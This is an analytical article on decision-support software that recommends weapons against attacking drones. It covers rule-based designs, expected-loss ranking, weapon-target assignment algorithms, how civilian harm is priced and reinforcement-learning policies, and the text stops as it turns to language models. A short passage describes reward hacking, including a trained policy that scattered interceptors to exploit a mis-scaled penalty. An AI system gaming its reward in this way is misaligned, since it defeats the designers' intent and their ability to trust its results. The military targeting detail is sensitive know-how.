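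Adding the remaining conditions (radio signal, health of each of the three weapons, collateral check) gives eight yes-or-no conditions and 256 combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all almost instantly. The rules name one weapon in 48 combinations, two weapons in 2 and none in 206. In 128 of those 206, the collateral check has failed, in 46 the weapon that the rules call for is not working, and the other 32 come from the two gaps. The combinations are not equally likely, so these counts do not show how often each outcome would occur. The 46 cases do show another weakness, which is that the rules have no second choice. If the missile launcher is out of order, a fast drone at long range gets no recommendation, even if a jammer is available.

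### One collateral check for every weapon

The health check produces a separate result for each weapon, but the collateral check produces one result for all of them. If debris from the drone could fall on people, the rules exclude the missile, the net and the jammer.

Bullard and colleagues designed for two settings, one of which is a packed stadium in a large American city. The ground under the drone would almost never be clear there, so the rules would recommend nothing. Yet they expected defenders to use jamming in crowded public places, where guns and missiles could not be used, and nets where a drone must come down under control. For the rules to recommend either, someone would have to enter the ground as clear, and the ground would then no longer prevent the rules from recommending a missile.

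Debris still matters with a jammer, because a jammed drone may fly out of control and fall. But the greater harm is usually interference, and the check has no condition for it. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) reports that interference can affect the radar, communications and GPS of passing airliners. In July 2026 the UK Civil Aviation Authority issued guidance to airspace users after a "dramatic increase" in jamming by the armed forces and police, according to sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026).

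Interference can endanger aircraft even when nothing falls from the sky. In March 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had set off collision alarms in several airliners near Reagan National Airport in Washington. Fortune (2025) reported that they had been testing anti-drone equipment on a frequency similar to that of the aircraft's warning system. Democrats on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee wrote in a letter that, according to the FAA, the Secret Service had run the system outside the agreed requirements. The 2018 check would stop a jammer if a neutral aircraft were within 1,000 yards, but it has no condition for a more distant aircraft that uses a nearby frequency.

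A laser would need another check, for aircraft beyond the target. WTOP News' *FAA says proper use of anti-drone lasers that prompted Texas airspace closures* (2026) reports that the FAA concluded in April 2026, after the closures, that crews could use the lasers safely. The agency did not publish the precautions this depends on. A recommender could have a check for each effector: falling debris and missed shots for the missile, the drone's landing place for the net, radio users within reach for the jammer, and aircraft along the beam for the laser. Each check would add rules and therefore more combinations to try.

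The students also left it unclear what should happen when a weapon fails a check. In their table, the weapon is removed from consideration. Elsewhere, they describe an alert, with a map that shows a school near the target, and the operator decides. The alert seems better for most weapons, because an operator facing a drone with a bomb may accept a risk that the rules would prohibit. Removing the weapon is easier to defend when it is a missile and there is a crowd below.

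### What the simulation tested

Bullard and colleagues tested their design in a computer simulation of a single object approaching a site. The five cases were a bird flying at random, a drone flying straight but not towards the site, a drone flying straight at the site, a friendly aircraft returning the coded reply, and an object that starts too close to the site. The software dismissed the bird and the friendly aircraft, kept watching the drone heading elsewhere, and recommended attacking the other two once they were within range or too close.

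The simulation could not have revealed the gaps or the overlap, because it left out the choice of weapon. It covered only the steps that determine whether an object is a bird, a friend, in range or a threat. The simulated drones flew at 10 to 50 feet a second (3 to 15 metres a second), far below the 100 mph threshold, and moved in two dimensions, with no altitude. The sensors never degraded and every weapon was ready. The students did no human-factors analysis, so it is unknown whether an operator would understand the recommendations or act on them in time. Their reference scenarios include a swarm of five to ten drones and a drone flying at 250 knots, but neither is among the five cases.

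The simulation also contradicts the rules it was supposed to check, in two places. The rules use radio signals, sound or a radar image to decide whether an object is man-made, but the simulation uses motion. It compares how far the object has moved over two time steps with how far it would have moved in a straight line. It treats the object as man-made if the distances are equal, and otherwise as a bird, whose track it drops. The students called this likely too simple for real use. Real position measurements always contain some error, so the two distances would almost never match exactly, and the software would drop nearly every drone as a bird. Even with some tolerance, it could drop a quadcopter in gusty wind or one that a pilot is steering around a building. Under the pairing rules, however, the same unsteady course at long range is a reason to recommend a missile.

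The second contradiction is that the engagement rule excludes anything that returns the coded reply, but the simulation checks distance before it checks for the reply, and recommends an immediate attack on anything too close. It would therefore recommend attacking a friendly drone coming home to its own base. None of the five cases included a drone that started inside the zone and returned the reply, so the fault did not show.

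Bullard and colleagues wrote that verifying the model was not a goal and that they had not completed it, yet they concluded that the simulation was enough to show that the logic was correct. The five cases the designers picked show only that the software followed the five paths they had in mind. Bullard and colleagues also recommended making a future version fully autonomous because human decisions take time, but their evidence does not support that step. An operator in the loop at least has a chance to notice that the drone under attack is the base's own.

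### The case for rules

Despite these flaws, rules are a reasonable way to build a recommender. Anyone can find the gaps, the overlap and the shared collateral check by reading the printed rules, without flight data or access to software. Few other designs allow this. Rules also always give the same answer for the same inputs, so after an accident, investigators could feed in the recorded track, see which rule applied and ask who had set its threshold.

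Exhaustive checks find the same kinds of fault in professional specifications. *Deterministic transitions*, a university lecture slide, describes a conflict in an earlier version of the specification for TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision. Under identical conditions, the specification allowed the system to move from sensitivity level 4 to either level 2 or level 5. The level determines how readily the system raises an alarm. One group of researchers found the conflict first, and a second group later found it by a different method, using formulas that checked for every possible conflict of this kind.

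*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) lists several simple rules that are common in real systems, such as taking the closest drone first or giving priority to drones heading for the most important zones. It describes them as quick to compute and easy to interpret, but poor at trade-offs when many drones arrive together. The 2018 pairing rules have this problem even with two drones, because they consider one track at a time. If the base has one missile left and two fast drones are approaching from long range, the rules assign a missile to each.

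Fixed thresholds can also make the recommendation unstable. For a slow drone on an unsteady course, the rules recommend a missile just outside half a mile and a net just inside it. With a position error of 20 metres, the recommendation for a drone near that line could switch between the two from one radar update to the next, while the operator is trying to read the screen. A designer can reduce this by requiring the drone to be well past the line before the recommendation changes.

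Checking the rules for gaps and overlaps also doesn't show whether their recommendations are good. The rules recommend a net for a drone flying steadily at 250 knots once it is within half a mile, because the net rule accepts any steady course. A checker would pass that row of the table because it has exactly one answer. But the drone would arrive in about six seconds, and the students noted that nets have a short range. To identify this as bad advice, the software needs estimates of how likely the net is to stop the drone and how much harm would follow if it missed. A recommender that ranks options by expected loss uses both estimates, but these rules contain neither.

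## Ranking options by expected loss

Instead of following fixed rules, a recommender can rank options by expected loss, which is the average harm that would follow if defenders made the same choice many times under the same conditions. For one drone and one effector, the formula is:

expected loss = (1 − p) × V + c + r

The defeat probability, p, is the estimated chance that the effector stops the drone, so 1 − p is the chance that the drone gets through. V, the value at risk, is the damage expected if it does. The term c covers unintended harm, such as falling debris or lost radio service, and r is the loss from using up the effector. The recommender ranks the option with the smallest total first. It can only add these terms if they share one scale, so somebody has to decide how a wrecked radar, a spent missile and an injured passer-by compare.

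### One drone

In this hypothetical case, a drone carrying explosives will do 100 points of damage if it reaches the air base. The base has a missile, an interceptor drone and a jammer. The jammer stops nine in ten drones that depend on a radio link for steering but only one in ten of the others, perhaps by disturbing their satellite navigation. If q is the chance that this drone depends on a link, the jammer's probability p of defeating it is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q.

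| Countermeasure | p | (1 − p) × V | c | r | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 0.85 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 40 |
| Interceptor drone | 0.60 | 40 | 2 | 4 | 46 |
| Jammer, if q = 0.8 | 0.74 | 26 | 5 | 0 | 31 |
| Jammer, if q = 0.5 | 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 55 |

The jammer ranks first if q is 0.8 and last if q is 0.5. Its expected loss is 95 − 80q, which drops below the missile's 40 once q exceeds about 0.69. The software estimates q mainly from radio sensor data, and in a city full of radio traffic it could easily estimate 0.8 when the correct value is 0.5.

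The 2018 rules allowed a jammer only when sensors had detected a radio signal. The formula makes better use of weak evidence than a yes-or-no condition, but its threshold is harder to see. The 0.69 is calculated from all the other numbers and changes when they do. If a crowd gathers under the missile's path and the missile's collateral cost rises from 15 to 25, the jammer only needs a lower expected loss than the interceptor drone to rank first, and a q of 0.62 is enough.

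A failed jamming attempt lowers q, the probability that the drone depends on a link. If q is 0.8, then of 100 drones like this one, 80 depend on a link and 20 do not. Jamming fails against 8 of the 80 and 18 of the 20, so 26 are still flying, and only 8 of those depend on a link. After the failed attempt, q is therefore about 0.31, the jammer's expected loss is 70, and the missile ranks first. Software that left q at 0.8 would recommend jamming again.

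V also has to reflect the chance that the drone is hostile. The quadcopter approaching the fence had a 0.56 chance of being hostile. If a hostile one would do 100 points of damage, the value at risk is 56. With q at 0.5, the expected loss is then 28 for the interceptor drone and 33 for the missile, so the missile no longer ranks first. The missile has the lower expected loss of the two only when V is above 76. Software that received only the label "hostile" would use 100 and recommend the missile.

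Watching the quadcopter has a p of zero, so its expected loss is the full 56 and it ranks last. This ranking is misleading because the formula treats watching as the final decision, while defenders can watch for 20 seconds and then act. Suppose a closer look settles whether the quadcopter is hostile, and the missile can still reach it afterwards. The defenders then fire only if it is hostile, with an expected loss of 40, and lose nothing if it is harmless. The expected loss of looking first is therefore 0.56 × 40, or about 22, compared with 28 for launching the interceptor drone at once. The formula also understates the loss from launching at once, because it has no term for bringing down a friendly drone. A designer who wants sensible advice about uncertain tracks has to add that term and calculate "look, then decide" as a separate option.

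### Several drones

A well-equipped base has several effectors that can act at once. The US Congressional Budget Office's 2026 report *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* estimates that a layered defence able to engage several drones at the same time would cost about $74 million for a typical installation.

Suppose two drones approach, each worth 100 points, and the base has two effectors. To keep the arithmetic short, c and r are zero.

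| Defeat probability | Drone 1 | Drone 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effector A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Effector B | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The best single pairing is A against drone 1, with a p of 0.9. If the recommender fixes that pairing first, only B remains for drone 2, where it is nearly useless. Comparing complete plans gives a different answer:

| Plan | Loss from drone 1 | Loss from drone 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
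| A on drone 1, B on drone 2 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| A on drone 2, B on drone 1 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Both on drone 1 | 3 | 100 | 103 |
| Both on drone 2 | 100 | 18 | 118 |

An operator who reads the best joint plan one drone at a time may take it for a mistake. The software proposes B against drone 1, although A is available and works better against that drone. If the operator switches drone 1 to A, the expected loss doubles. A recommender that plans jointly should therefore present the plan as a whole, or at least note that it is keeping A for drone 2. If the operator rejects one pairing, the software also has to recalculate the others.

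Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. In a general form it is:

total expected loss = Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ + Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢⱼ + rⱼ) × xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the number of effectors of type j that the plan sends against drone i. It must be a whole number, and the plan cannot use more of any type than the base has. Π multiplies the chances that each effector fails, which gives the chance that the drone survives them all, and Σ adds up the results. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003) uses only the first half of the formula, the expected value of the targets that survive. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) also covers a version that adds the cost of the weapons.

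Published loss functions often leave out collateral damage. The objective in *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) is the sum of surviving target value and weapon cost, although the paper's introduction presents better assignment algorithms as a way to minimise collateral damage. An algorithm that minimises this sum will minimise collateral damage only by chance, for instance when the cheapest weapon is also the least harmful.

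Multiplying the failure chances assumes that effectors fail independently, but they often don't. If the base jams the same drone twice with q at 0.8, the formula gives a survival chance of 0.26 × 0.26, or about 7 per cent. The correct figure is 17 per cent, because a drone without a radio link will probably survive both attempts. A plan that pairs a jammer with a control-takeover device has the same weakness, since both need a radio link to work.

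The formula also assigns value to the drone, while defenders mostly care about what the drone hits. Suppose four drones attack, two heading for a fuel depot and two for a radar. Each site is worth 100 points, and one drone is enough to destroy it. The base has two effectors, each with a p of 0.9. If each drone is valued at 100, all plans that engage two different drones score the same. But engaging one drone from each pair loses both sites, a loss of 200, while engaging both drones heading for the depot saves it with a probability of 0.81, for an expected loss of 119.

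Norkin gives formulas that calculate the loss by site in this way. Naeem, Masood and colleagues (2009) note in *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* that plans built around the defended sites are highly sensitive to errors in the input data. If the software misjudges where one of the drones is heading, it may give up the radar to save a depot that only one drone was going to attack.

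### Finding the best plan

With two effectors and two drones, there are four ways to assign every effector to a drone. With twenty of each, there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, and checking them all at a billion per second would take more than three billion years. Ahuja and colleagues credit Lloyd and Witsenhausen with proving in 1986 that this assignment problem is NP-complete. For every known exact method, the time needed in the worst case grows extremely fast with the number of effectors and drones.

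The multiplication in the formula makes the problem hard. How much B adds against a drone depends on which effectors are already assigned to it, so the software can't score each pairing once and add up the scores. Two special cases are easier. If all effectors are identical, the software can assign them one at a time to whichever drone gives the largest reduction in loss, and the result is optimal. If each drone may receive at most one effector, the pairings no longer interact, and standard methods for matching workers to jobs solve the problem quickly. The two-drone case is small enough for this kind of matching, which would find the plan with a loss of 50.

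Greedy methods apply the one-at-a-time approach to effectors that differ. Naeem and colleagues criticized most semi-automated tools in 2009 for working target by target in this way and failing when several targets arrived. Many such problems have diminishing returns, meaning each extra effector adds less than it would have added earlier. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026), a survey, gives the classic result that for problems with diminishing returns and a constraint such as "each effector goes to one drone", the greedy plan achieves at least half of the best possible value. In the two-drone case, it saves 100 points out of a possible 150.

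The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it covers only the value saved, not the remaining loss. Suppose two drones threaten equally valuable targets. Effector A would certainly stop either drone, while effector B would certainly stop drone 1 but never drone 2. The best plan sends A against drone 2 and B against drone 1, and loses nothing. A greedy method that sends A against drone 1 saves half the value, as the guarantee allows, but loses drone 2's target. The guarantee also assumes that adding an effector never makes the total worse, which no longer holds once the formula subtracts collateral harm and the cost of the effector.

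Moving one effector at a time may not improve a greedy plan. From the plan with a loss of 100, moving A raises the loss to 118 and moving B raises it to 103, so a method that accepts only improvements stops there. To find a better plan, it has to swap A and B at once. Ahuja and colleagues developed a search method that allows such exchanges among many effectors.

Exact methods avoid checking every plan by ruling out whole groups of them, an approach called branch and bound. In the two-drone case, the software might first find the plan with a loss of 50. It then considers all plans that send A against drone 1. Even if B could engage both drones at full strength, the loss would be 3 + 90, or 93. That is more than 50, so the software discards the group without checking each plan.

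These methods can now handle much larger problems. In 2003 Ahuja and colleagues reported that no existing exact method could solve a case with 20 weapons and 20 targets. They solved cases with up to 80 of each exactly, and found nearly optimal plans for 200 of each within a few seconds. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) describes a method that handles 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop and finds exact solutions in seconds to problems that had previously taken hours. The method starts with a small set of possible assignments and adds others only when they could improve the plan.

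Norkin takes logarithms to turn the product into a sum, then approximates the resulting curve with straight lines so that standard software can solve the problem. An example with 14 targets and 65 weapons of three types took 0.185 seconds on an ordinary laptop. The best plan still left three targets with a 64 to 80 per cent chance of surviving, because none of the weapons worked well against them. A recommender should therefore show both its top plan and the loss that would remain, since people may still need to take cover.

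A single base is unlikely to have more than a few dozen effectors ready at once, so computing time is no longer a good reason to settle for a greedy plan. *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment to Swarming Threats*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, proposed an exact-style optimiser that would run continuously on a general-purpose laptop and give a ship's operator real-time recommendations.

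Designers of large or scattered defences still have reasons to approximate. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026) assigns defending drones to attackers with a fast matching method. To allow two defenders on one attacker, it lists the attacker several times, with a smaller reward each time. This is quick, but the discount is fixed, whereas the second defender's real contribution depends on how good the first one is. Mammadov and colleagues remove the central computer. Each platform bids for targets according to how much its own weapon would reduce the loss, and the platforms settle conflicting bids by radio. In simulations this gave better plans with less communication than two earlier methods. It suits a network under attack, but the person approving the plan needs to see all of it in one place before anyone fires, and collecting it there requires some of the communication that the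 design avoids.

### Time windows, reloading and later waves

The assignment formula describes a single volley, in which every effector acts before any results are known. If there is time for a second attempt, the best single option may be better kept in reserve. With q at 0.5, the missile is the best single choice, with an expected loss of 40. If there is time for two attempts, the defenders can send the interceptor drone first, which adds 6 to the expected loss for collateral harm and wear, and fire the missile only in the 40 per cent of cases where the interceptor fails. The expected loss is then 6 + 0.4 × 40, or 22. Firing the missile first and keeping the interceptor drone in reserve gives 25 + 0.15 × 46, or about 32.

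Whether there is time to stop every drone depends on when each effector can reach each drone and how long it takes to aim again or reload. Suppose a laser needs 25 seconds per drone, and two drones will arrive in 40 and 60 seconds. If the laser takes the nearer one first, it finishes at 25 and 50 seconds and can stop both. If the later drone carries more explosive and the software always starts with the most dangerous track, the laser finishes with that drone at 25 seconds and is still working on the other when it arrives. The software should also calculate p for the moment an effector could launch after the operator's approval, because an estimate for the moment the recommendation appears will be too optimistic for anything that needs time to fly.

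Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, studied defenders who fire a fixed number of shots in each round and learn after each round which threats are still flying. They compared three aims: clearing all threats as soon as possible, maximising the chance of clearing them by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible on threats already stopped. If all threats are equally hard to stop, or the defenders have at most two shots per round, spreading the shots evenly is optimal for all three aims. This is useful because an even spread needs no estimate of p.

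When threats differ, the best plan does not always target the hardest one first. In one of their examples, the defenders have three rounds of three shots, and a single shot fails against the three threats with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. For the two aims with a deadline, the best first round sends two shots at the hardest threat, one at the next and none at the easiest, which can wait because one later shot will probably stop it. In another example, with four threats, three shots per round and failure probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the best first round sends one shot at each of the three easier threats and none at the hardest.

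Chen and colleagues proved that a simple greedy rule always achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible result when the aim is to avoid wasting shots. When the aim is to clear every threat by a deadline, they showed that their greedy rule has no such guaranteed minimum, even with two rounds, although it came close to the best plan in most of their numerical tests. Two assumptions limit how far these results apply to counter-drone systems. All threats count equally, so the model has no V or c. The model also requires defenders to use every available shot in every round, so holding fire is never an option, even though the paper mentions saving stock for later attacks as a reason to avoid waste.

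In the single-drone formula, r can account for the value of saving a weapon for a later threat. Suppose the base has one missile, and a fast drone that only the missile could stop might arrive before the next delivery. If it came, the base would lose 100 points without the missile and 30 with it (15 from the chance of a miss and 15 in collateral harm), so having the missile would save 70. Setting r to 10 therefore implies a one-in-seven chance that the fast drone will come. If the chance is 30 per cent, r should be 21, which raises the expected loss of using the missile against the present drone from 40 to 51 and makes the interceptor drone the better option.

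Discussions of r more often concern money. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS* describes how Western militaries are trying to restore a sustainable balance between the price of a shot and the price of a cheap drone. Over a long campaign, price determines how many effectors a base can have. But when a drone is two minutes away, the base has already paid for its missile, so r should depend on whether the base will need that missile more later.

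A recommender has to keep solving the problem as new tracks and better estimates arrive, and the best plan may change while an interceptor drone is already flying to its target. Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, designed a method that combines each attacker's time to reach the protected zone with the uncertainty about it, and limits how defenders switch targets. They proved that the first capture follows the first detection within a finite time, so defenders cannot keep switching targets forever without catching anything. The proof does not establish how many attackers get through after the first capture.

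### Where p and V come from

An exact method finds the best plan for the numbers it is given, but the values of p are often guesses. Naeem and colleagues take defeat probabilities from linked libraries of threats and weapons, which works only if somebody has tested each weapon against each type of drone in similar conditions. Physical models can fill gaps in the libraries, but they also need assumptions. In *Performance Evaluation of High Power Microwave Systems Against UAVs* (2025), the modelled probability rises to near certainty almost at once for a drone assumed to be vulnerable, but rises slowly and may stay low for one assumed to be shielded. An operator can't tell from the shape in a camera image which assumption fits.

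Expert estimates are the usual substitute. In *Cost-Efficient Defence Against Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2025), a student project for the Finnish defence company Patria, Korhonen, Lindell and colleagues asked company staff at what distances each device would be 10, 50 and 90 per cent effective, and drew a parabola through the three points. Such a parabola eventually turns back upwards, and the students noted that their curves for two guns did not work at longer distances. Beyond the turning point, a recommender that used such a curve without a cut-off would rate the gun as more effective the further away the drone was.

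The students' simulation also showed that bases with more defences suffered more losses, which they attributed to a probable bug. They noticed it because the result was absurd, but an error that only swapped the top two options would have looked like ordinary advice. They also planned to test how much the results depended on the estimates, but ran out of time.

V is even less certain than p, since no test can measure it. Korhonen and colleagues valued a headquarters at a million euros and every other position at half a million, and called the figures arbitrary. Sahni and Das (2026), in *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process*, derive their weights from the judgements of experts, who compare factors such as range, speed and intent two at a time. This makes the judgements explicit but doesn't guarantee a sensible result. One of their tables gives intent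 a weight of 0.15, but the ranking uses less than 0.01, and somebody who saw only the final list would have no reason to suspect that intent counted for so little.

When planners can't agree on values, Norkin proposes maximising the chance of stopping every attacker instead. In the two-drone case this gives the same plan, with a 56 per cent chance of stopping both drones, compared with 9 per cent for the greedy plan. But leaving out the values is still a judgement, because it treats a drone with a camera and a drone with a bomb as equally important.

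### Who sets the price of civilian harm

The missile's collateral cost of 15 implies a value for human life, even if nobody wrote one down. Suppose the missile's debris has a 1 per cent chance of killing somebody on the ground. A c of 15 then counts a death as 1,500 points, 15 times the damage the drone would do. If a death counts as 5,000 points, c is 50, the missile's expected loss is 75, and it ranks last. If a death counts as zero, the missile's expected loss is 25 and it ranks first, ahead of even the jammer with q at 0.8. This value can determine whether operators fire a missile over a road, though most of them will never see it.

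In practice the number might be a contractor's default, an analyst's estimate or the base commander's choice, and each of these people has an incentive that could bias it. For example, the base gets most of the benefit of stopping a drone, while people living nearby bear much of the collateral harm, so a commander who sets both V and c has a reason to set c too low. Whoever sets the number, a named person needs to approve it.

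The jammer's c raises a more practical problem, because it can change from minute to minute. Mitchell Institute (2026) argues that an air base commander must consciously manage use of the radio spectrum on and immediately around the base. Unless a recommender receives the results of that work, it will use the same 5 points on a quiet afternoon as when a rescue helicopter is talking to the tower.

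A designer can also set a limit on one kind of loss instead of assigning it a weight. Norkin does this for weapon cost by setting a ceiling, finding the best plan under it, and repeating this for a series of ceilings to produce a trade-off curve. A designer could do the same with civilian harm. With q at 0.5 and no ceiling on c, the missile ranks first. With any ceiling between 5 and 15, the interceptor drone ranks first, which cuts expected collateral harm from 15 points to 2 but raises expected damage from the attacking drone from 15 to 40. A commander can discuss that trade-off with lawyers and neighbours before any drone appears, without first agreeing on how to weigh a life against other losses. However, a ceiling can exclude an option over a tiny difference. Under a ceiling of 15, an option with an estimated c of 14.9 passes and one with 15.1 disappears. A recommender might therefore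 still show an option that just exceeds the ceiling, marked as forbidden, so that the operator can see how close it was.

### Showing near-ties

A ranking alone doesn't show whether the options are far apart or nearly equal. Sahni and Das rank nine kinds of air threat, and those in second to fifth place score 0.4055, 0.4027, 0.4004 and 0.3971. The scores rest on expert opinions that could easily shift by more than those gaps, so the order among the four means very little. A ranked list of countermeasures can have the same problem. For example, when q is 0.7, the jammer's expected loss is 39 and the missile's is 40.

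Software can calculate how far each estimate would have to move before the top choice changed. *Uncertainty Intervals for Robust Bottleneck Assignment* (2020) does this for the related problem of making the worst single pairing as good as possible. Its algorithms can alert a user that an assignment is fragile, but they don't propose a sturdier one. In the two-drone case, B's chance against drone 1 could fall from 0.7 to 0.2 before the best joint plan lost its lead, so the operator can approve the plan without worrying much about that estimate. However, the jammer's lead at a q of 0.7 disappears if q drops by little more than 0.01.

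Showing a range for each option also helps, provided the operator understands what it is for. If q could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, the jammer's expected loss is between 31 and 47, and the missile's is 40. The range shows that finding out more about q could change the decision. It doesn't affect the ranking for a single immediate choice, because expected loss changes in a straight line with q, so only the average estimate of q matters.

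Checking whether the drone depends on a radio link helps most when the two options are tied. With q at 0.7, suppose the operator could find this out for certain. If the drone does depend on a link, the operator jams it, with an expected loss of 15. If it doesn't, the operator uses the missile, with an expected loss of 40. Weighted by q, the average is 22.5, compared with 39 for choosing now. Checking therefore reduces the expected loss by about 16 points, while picking the better of the two nearly equal options without checking reduces it by 1. If there is time for two attempts, jamming first and keeping the missile ready has an even lower expected loss, about 19.

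When two options are nearly tied, the software should probably show them on a single line, such as "jammer or missile, depending on whether the drone uses a radio link", with the fastest way to find out beside it. If there is no time to find out, the software can list the option with less collateral damage first, which here is the jammer. As with the fixed thresholds, the order should change only when one option is clearly better. Otherwise, the options may switch places just as an operator reaches for the top one, and the operator may approve the wrong one.

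## Recommenders that learn or use language models

The recommenders described so far choose by methods their designers wrote down, so anyone who dislikes a recommendation can look up the threshold or the value of c behind it and change it. For a learned recommender, designers instead specify what counts as a good result, or start from a model already trained on a large body of text. Its trade-offs are stored in thousands or billions of numerical weights that nobody can read as rules. It may handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule, but people can find out how it behaves only by running it many times.

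### Learning from simulated attacks

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called a policy, by trial and error. At each step, the policy receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. A simulator works out what happens next and returns a number, called the reward. Over many steps, training adjusts the policy's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

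In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (August 2025), Alessandro Palmas trained a policy of this kind. In the simulation, four effectors defend three zones, with values of 2, 5 and 10, against 50 drones. The state includes the drones' recent positions, their estimated explosive power, where each effector is pointing and whether it is ready to fire. The action assigns one drone to each effector. When a drone hits a zone, the reward is minus the drone's explosive power times the zone's value. Otherwise it is zero.

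Palmas compared the policy, trained for 80 million steps, with a hand-written rule over 500 simulated attacks. On average, the drones did 40.7 per cent of the possible damage when the defence used the policy and 52.1 per cent when it used the rule.

The rule was a fairly weak baseline because it ranks drones by explosive power and distance from the zones, and ignores which way they are flying and where the effectors are pointing. The policy had information on both, so some of its advantage may come from better inputs. An optimiser could also use those inputs, but Palmas didn't test one. Palmas meant the policy to offer ranked targets for a person to approve, but the simulation fires automatically without approval, and the fastest drones can reach a zone within five seconds.

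It is also unclear how much of the 40.7 per cent any defence could have prevented. *Feasibility Ceilings Before Learning* (Babarytskyi, 2026) shows why this matters. The task was to place 25 interceptors where an approaching object was about to arrive. In an early version, even perfect placement would have succeeded only about 10 per cent of the time, and Babarytskyi spent five rounds adjusting the reward before working that out. In results from October 2026 on a later version, policies from three training runs that differed only in their random starting point succeeded in 12, 19 and 14 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent when the interceptors stayed where they were and 84 per cent with a geometric method.

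Babarytskyi recommends publishing three figures beside every learned result: the best score the set-up permits, the score for doing nothing and the score of a conventional method. The 15 per cent average isn't strong evidence against learning itself, because Babarytskyi did not try a network built around the structure of the problem and trained a plain one for 400,000 steps, while Palmas used 200 times as many.

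### What the reward leaves out

Palmas's reward has no term for falling debris, spent effectors or a friendly drone shot down, so training doesn't discourage any of them. In the single-drone case from the previous section, with q at 0.8, a reward like this would rank the missile first because it is the most likely to stop the drone. When collateral harm and the loss of the effector were included, the jammer ranked first, with a score of 31 against the missile's 40 (lower is better). Palmas's policy must also pick a target for every effector at every step, so it can't learn to wait.

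Reward hacking is when a program earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases in which the reward is flawed from cases in which the program finds a bug in its training environment. Designers need to write a new reward in the first case and repair the simulator in the second.

A reward term of the wrong size can do as much harm as a missing one. Babarytskyi summed the penalty over every pair of interceptors that flew too close together, but averaged the reward for covering the arrival point over the team. With 25 interceptors there are 300 pairs, so the possible penalty was more than ten times the possible reward. The policy seemed to have failed to learn, but it scattered the interceptors because scattering earned the most reward.

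Designers often add hints to the reward to speed up training. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates a 1999 proof that a hint leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

hint = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here φ scores a situation, s and s′ are the situations before and after the action, and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. If φ is higher when an interceptor is near its target, the hint adds reward for approaching and takes it back for retreating, so the policy gains nothing by flying back and forth. An ordinary penalty, like the one for flying too close, does not have this guarantee.

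*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to log measures of actual task performance separately from the training reward. For a recommender, these might be shots taken over roads, friendly drones hit and missiles left at the end. If the reward rises while these get worse, the reward omits something that matters.

Absolute prohibitions are more dependable when they are enforced outside the policy. Palmas's training software already removes downed drones from the list of choices, which made training about ten times faster. The same mechanism could remove the gun when its line of fire crosses a road, or every weapon when nobody has identified the track as hostile. The policy then couldn't pick them, whatever it had learned. It would still favour the missile among the remaining options, so the reward also has to account for collateral harm.

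### Where the simulator and the field differ

Palmas's simulated sensors locate each drone with a typical error of 25 to 75 centimetres, depending on the drone's size, compared with 20 metres for the notional radar in the earlier air-base case. The simulated drones follow preset paths and never react to the defence, and all four effectors use the same hit-probability curve. A policy trained under these conditions may depend on precision that a real site can't supply. Palmas lists detection gaps, decoys and field trials as future work.

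Babarytskyi measured one such difference. The simple model predicted that interceptors would settle 10 to 15 metres from their assigned positions, but in a run with full flight physics they settled 10 to 27 metres away.

Before relying on a learned policy, a site could run it and a conventional optimiser on the site's own recorded tracks and have people study the cases where the two disagree. This tests the policy's inputs and choices, but not the outcomes of the shots it recommends, because nobody fired them. For live use, the software needs a record of the range of conditions the policy was trained on. Outside that range, it should switch to the conventional method and tell the operator.

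Unfamiliar drones are a difference of the same kind, and it grows with time. Suppose a policy was trained on attacks in which 80 per cent of drones depended on a radio link, so the jammer stopped 74 per cent of all the drones. If the share that depends on a radio link later falls to 30 per cent, the jammer stops only 34 per cent, and its expected loss rises from 31 to 71, far above the missile's 40. Somebody can change q in the formula in a minute, but if q was not one of the policy's inputs, the developers have to retrain the policy. Until they finish, a fixed rule outside the policy, such as "offer the jammer only if the sensors detect a radio signal", would prevent the worst recommendations.

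### A language model in place of the formula

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT learns from very large amounts of text and can respond to a written description of a problem. Autenrieb and Ostermann of the German Aerospace Center used one to assign interceptors to incoming targets in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (November 2025). They wanted to avoid setting weights by hand.

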